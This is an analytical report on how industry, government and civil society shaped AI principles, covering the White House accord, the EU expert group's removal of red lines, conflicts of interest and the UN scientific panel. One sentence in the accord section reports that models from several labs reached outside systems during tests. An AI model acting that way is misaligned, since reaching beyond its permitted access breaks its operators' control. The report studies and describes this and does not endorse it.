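From the start, Singapore's advisory council included people from the foreign technology companies Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, as well as local companies and advocates for consumers and society. The agency that hosted the council both promotes and regulates the digital sector, so it had reasons to want large AI suppliers involved and to want their cooperation later. The framework that followed is a practical guide for companies that use AI, covering topics such as internal governance and communication with customers.

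In Japan and China the experts wrote principles that resemble the OECD's. The Japanese principles cover privacy, security and fairness, as well as fair competition and innovation. A council of ministers then adopted them, much as the OECD's member governments adopted the text that grew out of AIGO's work. The Chinese committee, which worked under the science ministry that had picked its members, published its principles itself. Britain's AI Council wrote a roadmap rather than principles. It made recommendations on research, skills, data and public trust, and the government drew on them for its national AI strategy, published in September 2021.

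### The White House accord: six companies and a president

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump hosted technology executives at a White House lunch and signed a voluntary safety agreement with six of them. Jensen Huang signed for the chip company Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. No one from a university, a civil society group, a union or another government signed.

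Trump posted the text on his social network, Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, with one page for signatures. Most reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The fullest account of the wording, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

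In the accord, the companies that train and deploy the most advanced models agree to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
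3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The part about preventing hacking responded to recent events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, three of the six signatories, had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during tests.

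The accord is a principles document, but narrower than those from the EU, the OECD or UNESCO. Press accounts mention no provisions on fairness or privacy. The accord also gives outsiders only a small role. Each company is to "partner with" its external auditor, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to update the standards. The text allows for the four layers to become law later, but the companies commit to them either way.

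### Who wrote the accord, and who was consulted

A company executive, Zuckerberg, seems to have written the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation he had the week before, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives the rest of the account, based on reporting by Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at the dinner. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped to win support among the guests.

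Politico's five sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The account depends on anonymous sources, but two news organisations arrived at it separately, and it fits Zuckerberg's public remarks. He told reporters the accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could agree to.

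The only people known to have contributed to the text are company executives and government officials. None of the reports mentions any consultation with academics, unions, civil society or independent safety researchers. Staff could have consulted outside experts without reporters finding out, but only about a week passed between the dinner and the signing, which was too short for public consultations like those the Commission and UNESCO ran on their drafts.

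For *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained the list of acceptances on the morning of the event. It had 31 confirmed attendees, and they identify 29 by name or job title. The other two may be the hosts, Trump and Johnson.

| Guests identified before the lunch | Number |
|---|---|
| Company executives and investors | 18 |
| David Sacks, investor and former White House AI adviser | 1 |
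| Government officials | 10 |
| Academia, civil society, trade unions | 0 |
| Total | 29 |

With Sacks included, business had 19 of the 29 places, or 66%. That is twice industry's share at Bletchley and well above its share in any of the expert groups counted so far. The ten officials included the vice-president, the Treasury and commerce secretaries and the national cyber director. These figures come from a list of expected attendees, which may not match who came.

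Only six of the 18 executives and investors signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came to the lunch, but neither company's name is on the accord, according to Stan. Some of the others had less reason to sign because they lead investment firms or companies such as the memory-chip maker Micron, and the commitments are for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon both build AI models and sell access to other companies' models, so the agreement leaves out two important suppliers. Accepting an invitation to lunch is also different from agreeing to serve on a drafting group.

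Some guests also had financial ties to the host's political movement. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. It also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. No organisation present represented people with that worry, unless one counts the elected officials or Amodei, who has publicly called for slower development.

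Amodei and Sacks disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks, who did not sign, declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu describes the accord as a way of formalising industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties or deadlines.

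The next stage may involve industry just as closely. Trump said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, and that he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He named no candidates for the committee that day.

The lunch was the second such White House meeting in two months. In early August, officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy around those rules. The seats counted as "industry" can therefore all belong to the largest companies, whose interests may differ from those of smaller competitors. Ireland's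 council, by contrast, included four people from small firms as well as people from OpenAI and Amazon.

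## The case that industry seats weaken the text

No rival draft of the White House accord is known, so nobody can see what people from outside industry and government would have put in it. The European Commission's HLEG offers better evidence of the effect of industry seats. Industry held a little under half of its seats, members argued over the ethics guidelines for nine months, and some who lost arguments later talked to journalists. They believe that industry members turned absolute limits on AI into points for discussion, and that companies gained from the exercise whatever the text contained, because it delayed binding law.

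### Two members and a list

The best-known account comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented Europe's universities in the group. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, had the task of defining red lines. A red line is a use of AI that a document rules out altogether and does not weigh against benefits. The two men held several workshops and drew up a list, which included:

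- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring citizens, as happens in China
- automatic identification of people by facial recognition
- AI systems that operate in disguise

According to Metzinger, the industry members then pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the entire document, and it was. "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document," he complained. He argued that some things, fundamental rights above all, should not be negotiable.

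Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave the same reporters a similar account. She said that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI, especially Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that the red lines disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Pachl called the group "too industry-dominated" and found it remarkable that it had no academic expert on data protection. The article first appeared on the German site Netzpolitik, and the headline of the English version blamed industry outright.

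Whether a text calls a use of AI a red line or a "concern" affects what a government can do. If a government wants to score its citizens, a red line rules that out, while a "concern" asks it to weigh and record the drawbacks, after which it may still go ahead. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, explains that civil society organisations ask for red lines when a use of AI carries risks too high for a society to take. Those risks often fall hardest on long-marginalised people. Better safeguards or more paperwork would not resolve that objection.

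### From red lines to critical concerns

The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The red lines had already been deleted by December, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal the change. The law firm Freshfields, which took part in workshops on the guidelines, described a leaked earlier draft that listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory" under the heading "Red Lines for the application of AI". In the published draft, the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI". So the most important change happened inside the group, before the public consultation.

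The December draft preserves a trace of the dispute. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence began the section by noting that it had "sparked lively discussions" and that members "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed uses raised concerns. Since the group worked by consensus, opponents could block a ban just by continuing to disagree.

Between December and April the wording changed again, and not always in industry's favour.

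| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by governments | Citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government" | That sentence is gone; scoring needs "a clear justification" and must be proportionate and fair |
| Covert AI | A human "always has to know" whether the other party is a machine | Human beings "should always know" |
| Identifying people | The default assumption is that people have not consented | The default is gone; the use needs a clear basis in existing law |
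| Autonomous weapons | Supports the European Parliament's call for binding rules, but notes that such weapons can reduce collateral damage | Same support, without the remark about collateral damage |
| Conflicts between principles | "There is no set way to deal with such trade-offs" | Where no acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form" |

The sentence on government scoring is the clearest loss. It was effectively a red line, though not labeled as one, and in December it was still in the chapter on fundamental rights, apart from the disputed list of concerns. The list also moved, from the end of the chapter on ethical purpose in December to the very end of the document in April, where it was paired with a list of AI's benefits.

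Other changes made the text stricter. The final version's warning about scoring covers private actors as well as public authorities, which business lobbyists are unlikely to have asked for. The rule on trade-offs is also new. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, quotes it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), her account of the drafting. She also shows that the final text describes some rights, such as human dignity, as "absolute" and excludes them from any balancing. Klöver and Fanta's claim that the text no longer contained any unalterable principles therefore goes too far.

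Still, a general rule like this is weaker than a named list. It lets the developer judge whether an acceptable trade-off exists, and few companies will conclude that their own product has no acceptable trade-off.

Smuha also offers a more innocent explanation for the language of trade-offs. Klöver and Fanta presented talk of "tensions" as the replacement for the red lines. According to Smuha, several of the more than 500 people and organisations that commented on the draft had asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section to answer them. Both accounts could be true, since the draft that replaced the red lines already mentioned tensions, and the consultation gave members a reason to expand on them.

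### Ethics washing

Metzinger's time in the group led him to accuse companies more broadly of ethics washing, by which he meant taking part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. Smuha traces the term to a 2018 book chapter by Ben Wagner about ethics as an escape from regulation.

Companies can delay legislation by organising a debate about ethics or joining one that a government has set up. The debate gives politicians something to show voters. While it lasts, a new law looks premature because the experts haven't finished, and companies can go on selling products that the law might have restricted. When the guidelines arrive, they are voluntary, and a new discussion starts about how to apply them. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2019), who worked with Metzinger on some late and unsuccessful additions to the guidelines, quotes Metzinger's charge that industry cultivates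 such debates "to buy time".

Metzinger thought politicians did this too, using ethics theatre as a substitute for regulation. This reminded Klöver and Fanta of three German government panels on data ethics, digital policy and competition. Their company examples were the AI ethics institute in Munich that Facebook pays for and the guidelines that firms from Google to SAP had written for themselves.

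On this argument a company benefits even if the guidelines are excellent, which helps explain Metzinger's mixed verdict. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints extracts from his April 2019 newspaper article, in which he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and a compromise he was not proud of. He also called them the best in the world on the subject, and noted that the United States and China had nothing comparable. These views are compatible because much of his complaint was about the text's purpose. He saw the talk of trustworthy AI as decoration for an investment strategy.

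Klöver and Fanta report one case in which work on ethics delayed discussion of law within a single group. In November 2018 the HLEG stopped discussing laws for its policy recommendations because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the proposals on regulation, and DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter rules.

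The pause doesn't seem to have caused much delay, though. The December draft gave May 2019 as the due date for the recommendations, and the group published them on 26 June. It is harder to tell whether the whole exercise delayed legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, nearly six years after the guidelines. But EU laws are slow anyway. The EU's general data protection law took more than six years from proposal to application, while the AI Act's prohibitions took less than four.

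Smuha adds that the Commission never declared a moratorium on new rules and was already reviewing existing ones with AI in mind. Its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in 2019 to propose legislation on AI within 100 days of taking office. In February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a consultation document. This gave companies more time, but nobody can say whether the Commission would have legislated sooner without convening the experts.

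According to Smuha, some people who commented on the draft had raised the same suspicion, because they thought it mixed up ethics and law in a way that suggested ethics washing. The group formed a small legal task force to go through the text. It separated legal duties from ethical ones, so that an AI system would have to be lawful, ethical and robust to count as trustworthy, and it repeated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation. Smuha also thought it unfair to blame the group for writing voluntary guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them. This is a good defence of the members but not of the Commission, which had chosen to ask for guidelines first.

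By 2020 Metzinger was directing his anger at the Commission. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had published its White Paper without waiting for the experts' final results. Members had to read about it in the press. The White Paper did not mention autonomous weapons, and they wondered whether the arms industry had intervened, though they offered no evidence. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Their former opponents from industry hardly appear in the article. If the Commission ignored the group's work as thoroughly as they say, it also ignored the industry members' contributions.

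### Members who saw it differently

Metzinger and Pachl lost the argument over the red lines, so they may remember their opponents as more united than they were. Because the meetings were confidential, outsiders cannot tell who argued for removing the red lines and who merely went along.

A third member, Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, supports them in general terms. In *Laying down the law on AI*, she and her colleague Daniel Leufer argued that the imbalance in the group "gave out-sized influence to industry concerns" and asked the Commission to lay down red lines itself. But they supported the guidelines' values and praised the decision to base the principles on human rights, which they thought would make the principles easier to turn into law. They also wrote that business representatives were a majority, which the member lists don't support. They didn't describe any particular deletion,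 so there are still only two witnesses to who removed the red lines.

Smuha's account supports the opposite view. She writes that the group had to reach consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the rest. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did. Disagreements on the most controversial points often had nothing to do with members' sectors. One of her examples is the passage on artificial general intelligence, where two academics threatened to leave if the warnings stayed in. Another is the principle of beneficence, or "do good", which was in the December draft but not in the final text. It had included "wealth maximization" among the good things AI could do, so removing it did not obviously benefit companies.

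Her evidence has limits too. She wrote in her own name, but she had run the process and had reason to defend it. She saw no split between industry and the other members in the disputes she discusses, but those don't include the argument over red lines. Although the rules stopped any bloc from imposing a text, a bloc could still delay one.

The absence of dissenting opinions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a member who thought the guidelines were the best available, as Metzinger did, had good reason to sign them. Industry members were not all on one side either, since Bergmann, who worked on the list with Metzinger, was a company employee.

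Outsiders who commented in the public consultation disagreed about the draft. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that generally opposes strict regulation of technology, found its tone too negative. It warned that demonising people who work on AI would put European students off the field, and said the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". Others found the draft too optimistic, according to Smuha. When the final version came out, the German technology association Bitkom (2019), which belongs to DigitalEurope, welcomed it at once. Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, wanted the guidelines to be the basis for every company that develops or uses AI in Europe. A lobby might welcome a text because lobbying had weakened it, or because its members could accept it from the start.

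Studying the wording itself is one way around the unreliable memories. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) did this with the final guidelines and the later policy recommendations in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* They treat "trustworthy AI" as an empty signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning stays open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. Companies can take "trustworthy" to mean technically reliable, while ethicists take it to mean morally acceptable. Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that such coalitions always have a leading partner, and that here it was industry.

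They give three reasons. First, the guidelines take the spread of AI for granted and bring in ethics afterwards to limit the damage. Second, the section on tensions covers conflicts between ethical principles, such as autonomy and the prevention of harm, but not conflicts between ethics and profit, such as a recruitment tool that saves a company money but discriminates against women. Third, the questions in the checklist at the end, such as whether you assessed the data in your data sets, can only be meant for managers, which leaves much of the judging to the companies under examination.

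The last two points are persuasive, and they don't depend on anyone's memory of the meetings. The first point fits badly with the rule that some systems should not proceed at all. The study also can't establish who put the wording there. The Commission had asked for practical guidance that developers could use, so a group of philosophers with the same instructions might also have written its checklist for managers. Stamboliev and Christiaens call their reading partial and say that industry's leading position doesn't mean it consistently silenced ethical criticism.

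### What became of the four red lines

In his April 2019 article, Metzinger predicted that only the next Commission could realistically draw convincing red lines. But in June 2019, before the next Commission took office, the group itself called on governments to ban mass-scale scoring of individuals and asked the EU to consider binding rules for the other critical concerns. This is evidence against the view that industry members would never accept a prohibition, because the group's membership had barely changed since April. The industry members may have found this ban easier to accept because it was addressed to governments and would affect few European companies.

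The AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some AI practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Metzinger and Bergmann's four proposals fared very differently.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Prohibited, for public and private bodies, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated setting |
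| Automatic facial identification | Police may not use it live in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing persons, preventing terrorist attacks and tracing suspects in serious crimes |
| Covert AI | Allowed, but providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the law, which does not apply to AI used only for military purposes |

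Statewatch, a civil liberties group, also counts predictive policing and emotion recognition among the prohibited practices, and neither was on the list Metzinger described. A Council of Europe guide to the Act groups the prohibitions under seven headings, one of which covers systems that manipulate or deceive people. A chatbot posing as a human could fall under that heading, but the European Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions exclude deceptive systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm.

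So two of the four proposals came back as prohibitions with conditions, and campaigners have fought over the conditions ever since. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports that more than 20 organisations asked the Commission for better protection against biometric systems, for which the law makes exceptions. AlgorithmWatch wants the Commission to make clear that the ban on social scoring covers practices that already exist in Europe. It also warns that an agency could avoid the Act by rebuilding an AI system as a set of fixed rules that poses the same risks to the public. It cites SyRI, which the Dutch authorities used to look for welfare fraud, as an example of how much harm a seemingly simple system can do.

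The Act's history partly supports the case against industry seats. Prohibitions that the expert group could not agree on in 2018 became possible once elected governments and the European Parliament were deciding by vote. But the most extreme form of ethics washing, in which debate replaces law, did not happen in the EU. Autonomous weapons are a poor test of either claim, because member states largely control defence and the Commission had little power to ban such weapons.

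### Framing without a seat

Companies can also influence lawmakers without helping to draft anything, by supplying the ideas lawmakers use to think about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looked for this influence in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented and coded 15 hours of testimony by theme. Industry witnesses, and then senators, repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because the alternative is Chinese values.

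The most convincing example is how the hearings described AI's benefits. At the first, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but admitted that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. He also said he didn't expect a pause in AI development, although two of the witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter asking for one.

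The other examples are weaker because the senators spoke before the industry witnesses. Leach pairs William Dally of the chip company Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also worried about Chinese values at the first hearing, four hearings before the company executive whose warning about China Leach quotes. The senators may have picked up these ideas from industry elsewhere or already held them.

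Leach also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and in one place puts the industry's share at ten out of sixteen. By the affiliations in the study's list, eight of the 21 witnesses (38%) worked for technology companies. The number reaches ten only if it includes Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, both professors, whom Leach classes under both academia and industry. Three more witnesses came from media companies and their trade associations, which were in dispute with AI firms over the use of journalism. The last hearing featured critics such as Margaret Mitchell, who used to work at Google.

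The study also does not examine whether the ideas reached legislation. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced models. Legislators captured by industry would not be expected to want this, but Altman himself had suggested licensing at the first hearing.

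## The case for industry and technical experts in the room

Others in the industry besides Altman have spoken up for binding rules. *Tech at the Table* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, surveyed 32 private-sector actors about their part in international AI governance. The largest group of respondents, though perhaps not a majority, thought stronger mandatory accountability would benefit both their own organisations and the public. As the researchers point out, 32 respondents can't speak for business as a whole. Organisations that answer surveys on accountability are probably the ones that fear it least, and a company that already pays for careful testing gains when the law makes its competitors pay too. Even so, the answers are a reason not to assume that every industry participant opposes rules.

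Companies know the systems and are the ones who would have to apply the principles, so most arguments for inviting them don't depend on their good intentions.

### What companies can offer

Officials often cannot see how companies develop the most advanced models. The Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* lists the belief that they can among the mistaken assumptions behind current frameworks. A developer knows what data went into a model, which tests it failed and which safeguards its users bypass. People who write a transparency principle without that knowledge may demand an explanation that the system can't supply, or overlook a record that would help an investigator.

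The European Commission (2022) defended the HLEG's membership on similar grounds, saying that it needed people who understood research, development and deployment, data protection, business, law and society. This justifies including a good number of companies, since a bank and an aircraft maker use AI differently, but it is a weaker defence of their share of the seats. Consumer, disability and privacy groups also differ from one another, yet six people represented all of civil society. Pachl had also found no academic expert in data protection among the members, although the Commission listed that subject among those it needed.

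Companies also have to put the principles into practice. A voluntary text has an effect only if engineers and managers change what they build. The Council of Europe gives a similar reason for its partnership with internet companies, which is that they "provide and control the digital infrastructure" (quoted in slides by McNeil at Canada's Brock University). People who helped write a principle are also more likely to understand it and explain it to their colleagues.

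Finally, only a company can promise what it will do with its own models. The White House accord was possible because the people who signed it could commit companies such as Meta or Google. The UN has also sought out executives. In July 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency were setting up an AI for Good Global Commission, to be chaired by Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. The members included Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had earlier sat in the OECD's AIGO as OpenAI's policy director. But an invitation doesn't oblige a company to promise anything, as Amazon's absence from the White House accord shows.

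The more a host needs companies to carry out a text, the more those companies can gain by threatening to leave. Thomas Metzinger told EUobserver that industry members of the HLEG made this threat over the red lines, saying "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving". Academics made the same threat over the passage on artificial general intelligence. A philosopher's departure embarrasses the host, but a large company's also takes away some of the text's practical effect.

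The New York researchers propose three design rules, which they call role-based participation, independently assessable reporting and structural accountability. Under these rules, a host would decide in advance why each company is there, what information it must provide in a form that outsiders can check, and what it answers for afterwards. In an interview for the Center on International Cooperation's *Governing the Machine*, Nur Laiq, one of the four researchers, said that both companies and civil society should be involved, but with strict transparency and conflict-of-interest rules so that cooperation with technology firms "doesn't turn into institutional capture".

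The White House lunch met none of these conditions in public. The Council of Europe's CAHAI met some of them, since its published rules set out who could vote, speak and draft. A host that followed the proposal would also have to decide which companies to include. The researchers reject the idea that the private sector is unified, and a chip maker, a model developer and a retailer that buys AI know different things and have different things to lose.

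### Mapping the EU group's members and ideas

Seat counts would matter less if experts from every sector already thought alike. Nicola Palladino, in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, tested whether the HLEG's members did. An epistemic community, in the political scientist Peter Haas's definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

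- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
- a common policy goal

Palladino, of the University of Salerno, thinks such communities can protect rights where law struggles to. Digital companies work across borders, and the design of their software determines what people can do with it, so engineers need to build rights into systems. On this view, company researchers are an advantage in an expert group because they can take its ideas back to the people who write the code.

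Palladino collected the biographies and CVs of the 52 members and linked any two who had ever belonged to the same organisation, whether as employees, students or members. This produced a network of 29 people, a separate one of 7, and 16 people with no link to anyone else in the group. The large network had three clusters, one around the engineers' association IEEE and technical universities, another around IBM and national advisory bodies, and a third around European institutions such as the College of Europe and EU agencies. All seven in the small network worked for private firms.

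The table shows how many members in each part had a past or present affiliation of each main kind. One person can be counted in several rows.

| Affiliation | Linked network (29) | Second network (7) | No links (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Academic institutions | 22 | 2 | 5 |
| Government bodies | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Civil society | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The first row adds up to 32 of the 52 members with some tie to the private sector, more than any published count of industry seats. Some of those ties were slight, since Palladino's private category includes small consultancies and think tanks that members had founded themselves. The bottom row, which matters more for his argument, shows that only 3 of the 29 people in the main network had a civil society background, against 5 of the 16 outsiders. If a community existed before the group met, it consisted mostly of academics,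 many of whom had also worked with companies, and most of the campaigners were outside it.

Palladino then studied what the members believed. He collected their articles, blog posts, reports and public statements on AI, coded the ideas in them by hand, and linked ideas that the same person had expressed. He found usable texts for 40 of the 52 members. The ideas formed a single network, which he takes to mean that members shared an overlapping set of concepts whatever their affiliation. The most common idea, expressed by 28 members, was that AI brings both potential and risks. Another 25 members mentioned human-centric AI, 24 mentioned building values into design, 23 mentioned transparency, 23 mentioned the responsibility of those who run AI systems, and 22 mentioned human rights.

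The members disagreed only about regulation. Business people warned that heavy-handed rules would hold back AI, while civil society and the more politically engaged members wanted new laws for it. Palladino thinks the two sides were closer than in earlier fights over the internet. He found that most members preferred an ethical approach grounded in fundamental rights and supported by certification or an oversight body.

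He concludes that the HLEG brought together a community strongly committed to fundamental rights, and that it influenced later policy. The published guidelines repeat almost all the shared ideas. The Commission endorsed them in April 2019 and drew on them in its 2020 White Paper, which suggested binding requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk uses. More than 12 other policy documents from 2019 and 2020 mention the guidelines, including the AI strategies of Italy, Norway and Malta. The companies AXA, IBM and SAP endorsed or cited them in their own policies.

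### How far the shared vocabulary goes

Palladino's study is the most systematic evidence that the HLEG was more than a bargaining session between sectors, but it has several weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges.

He preferred texts from before the Commission set up the group, but used later ones where he found nothing earlier. A member who wrote about "human-centric AI" in 2019 may have picked up the phrase in the meetings. For members who represented organisations, he also used their organisations' position papers, which may not reflect what the individual thought. So the study can't fully separate an existing community from one the meetings created, or from members who had only learned to use the same terms. The first map has a similar limit. Two people who attended the same university 20 years apart count as linked, and some of the ties in the European cluster run through Max Planck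 institutes in different cities.

The single network of ideas is also weak evidence of agreement. One person who mentions both privacy and safety is enough to link them, so 40 people writing about AI ethics would almost certainly produce a connected map. The counts are more informative and show moderate agreement. Ten ideas appear in the texts of more than half of the 40 members, while lawful AI appears in 17 texts and accountability in 14. A member who didn't mention an idea may still have agreed with it.

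The more serious problem is that people could use the same words to mean different things. A consumer organisation and a software company can both call for accountability, when the first means fines and compensation and the second means an internal review. The difference only becomes clear when someone asks who will enforce the principle and who will pay for it. Palladino found his one split here, over regulation. He treats it as an exception to a broad consensus, but a disagreement over regulation affects what every other shared word will require of a company. Stamboliev and Christiaens drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that "trustworthy AI" united people because it left such questions open. The coded statements fit either reading.

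The meetings were confidential, so Palladino could only compare what members had written before or outside them with what the group published. This method would miss the removal of the red lines, because a list of the ideas members kept does not include a ban they dropped.

Palladino's evidence of influence is also open to question. He notes that the Commission's April 2018 strategy, published before it had appointed any members, already tied AI ethics to public trust and European leadership. When the Commission later praised the guidelines, it was partly praising its own ideas. Palladino also cites research showing that the Commission sometimes uses experts to support a position it already holds. The guidelines' influence was also incomplete. EUobserver reports that the AI Act proposal used only five of their seven requirements, and that in a footnote the Commission called environmental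 and social well-being "too vague for a legal act".

The corporate endorsements support the argument for inviting companies, since AXA, IBM and SAP all had people in the group. But citing guidelines takes little effort. Palladino also suggests that communities like this one can change how companies behave, and discusses IBM's 2020 announcement that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. The announcement followed the police killing of George Floyd, which is a more obvious cause. He adds that IBM soon disappointed human rights advocates by not saying what it would do in practice, and he ends by calling for independent outside oversight.

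### Who pays the independent experts

The argument for technical experts assumes that at least some of them are independent. Palladino's study shows that most members of the HLEG did not have to be. The Commission appointed 19 of the 52 in a personal capacity, while 30 represented organisations, one represented the shared interest of small technology firms and two represented public bodies. Nobody expected SAP's employee to be neutral about the company, so the dispute is mostly about academics.

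EUobserver linked members' institutions, including the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft, to technology industry money, often in the millions of euros. It also described two members in detail. Luciano Floridi ran a digital ethics lab at Oxford with money from Google and Microsoft, and declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles published while he was in the group. In 2019 he also joined Google's advisory council on AI, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe throughout his membership. He was also a fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, where Google, Facebook and Microsoft were paying members.

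Both denied any conflict of interest. Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom". Renda replied that he had got his post by applying for it, that Google had taken no part in the selection, and that it had never interfered with his work.

Both replies could be true and still not settle the matter. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto, who has compared technology companies' lobbying with that of tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Academics who are critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund, so academics who favour technology are over-represented among the experts available to governments. Declarations of interests can't correct this imbalance, because every one of them may be honest.

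Still, funding was a poor guide to how individuals behaved in the HLEG. Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the EU text, and the group refused. One of the critics, Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, which was on EUobserver's list, said people were angry about the gap between Google's guidelines and its practice. Access Now also receives money from technology companies, yet it campaigned for regulation and red lines.

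A host that barred everyone with ties to industry would lose much of the expertise it wanted. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who turned down Google funding, told EUobserver that AI researchers find it almost impossible to avoid industry money, which he considers a huge problem. Publishing these ties is more practical than barring people who have them, but the Commission refused to release its experts' declarations of interest.

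### The UN's scientific panel

The UN faces the same question with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, after more than 2,600 people applied. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments and other participants, but doesn't write principles. Members serve in a personal capacity, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ* they must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

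The panel's first report appeared around the start of July 2026. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the report named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as rooted in technology wealth. The report gave no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues wrote that this "is not evidence of capture", but objected that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust.

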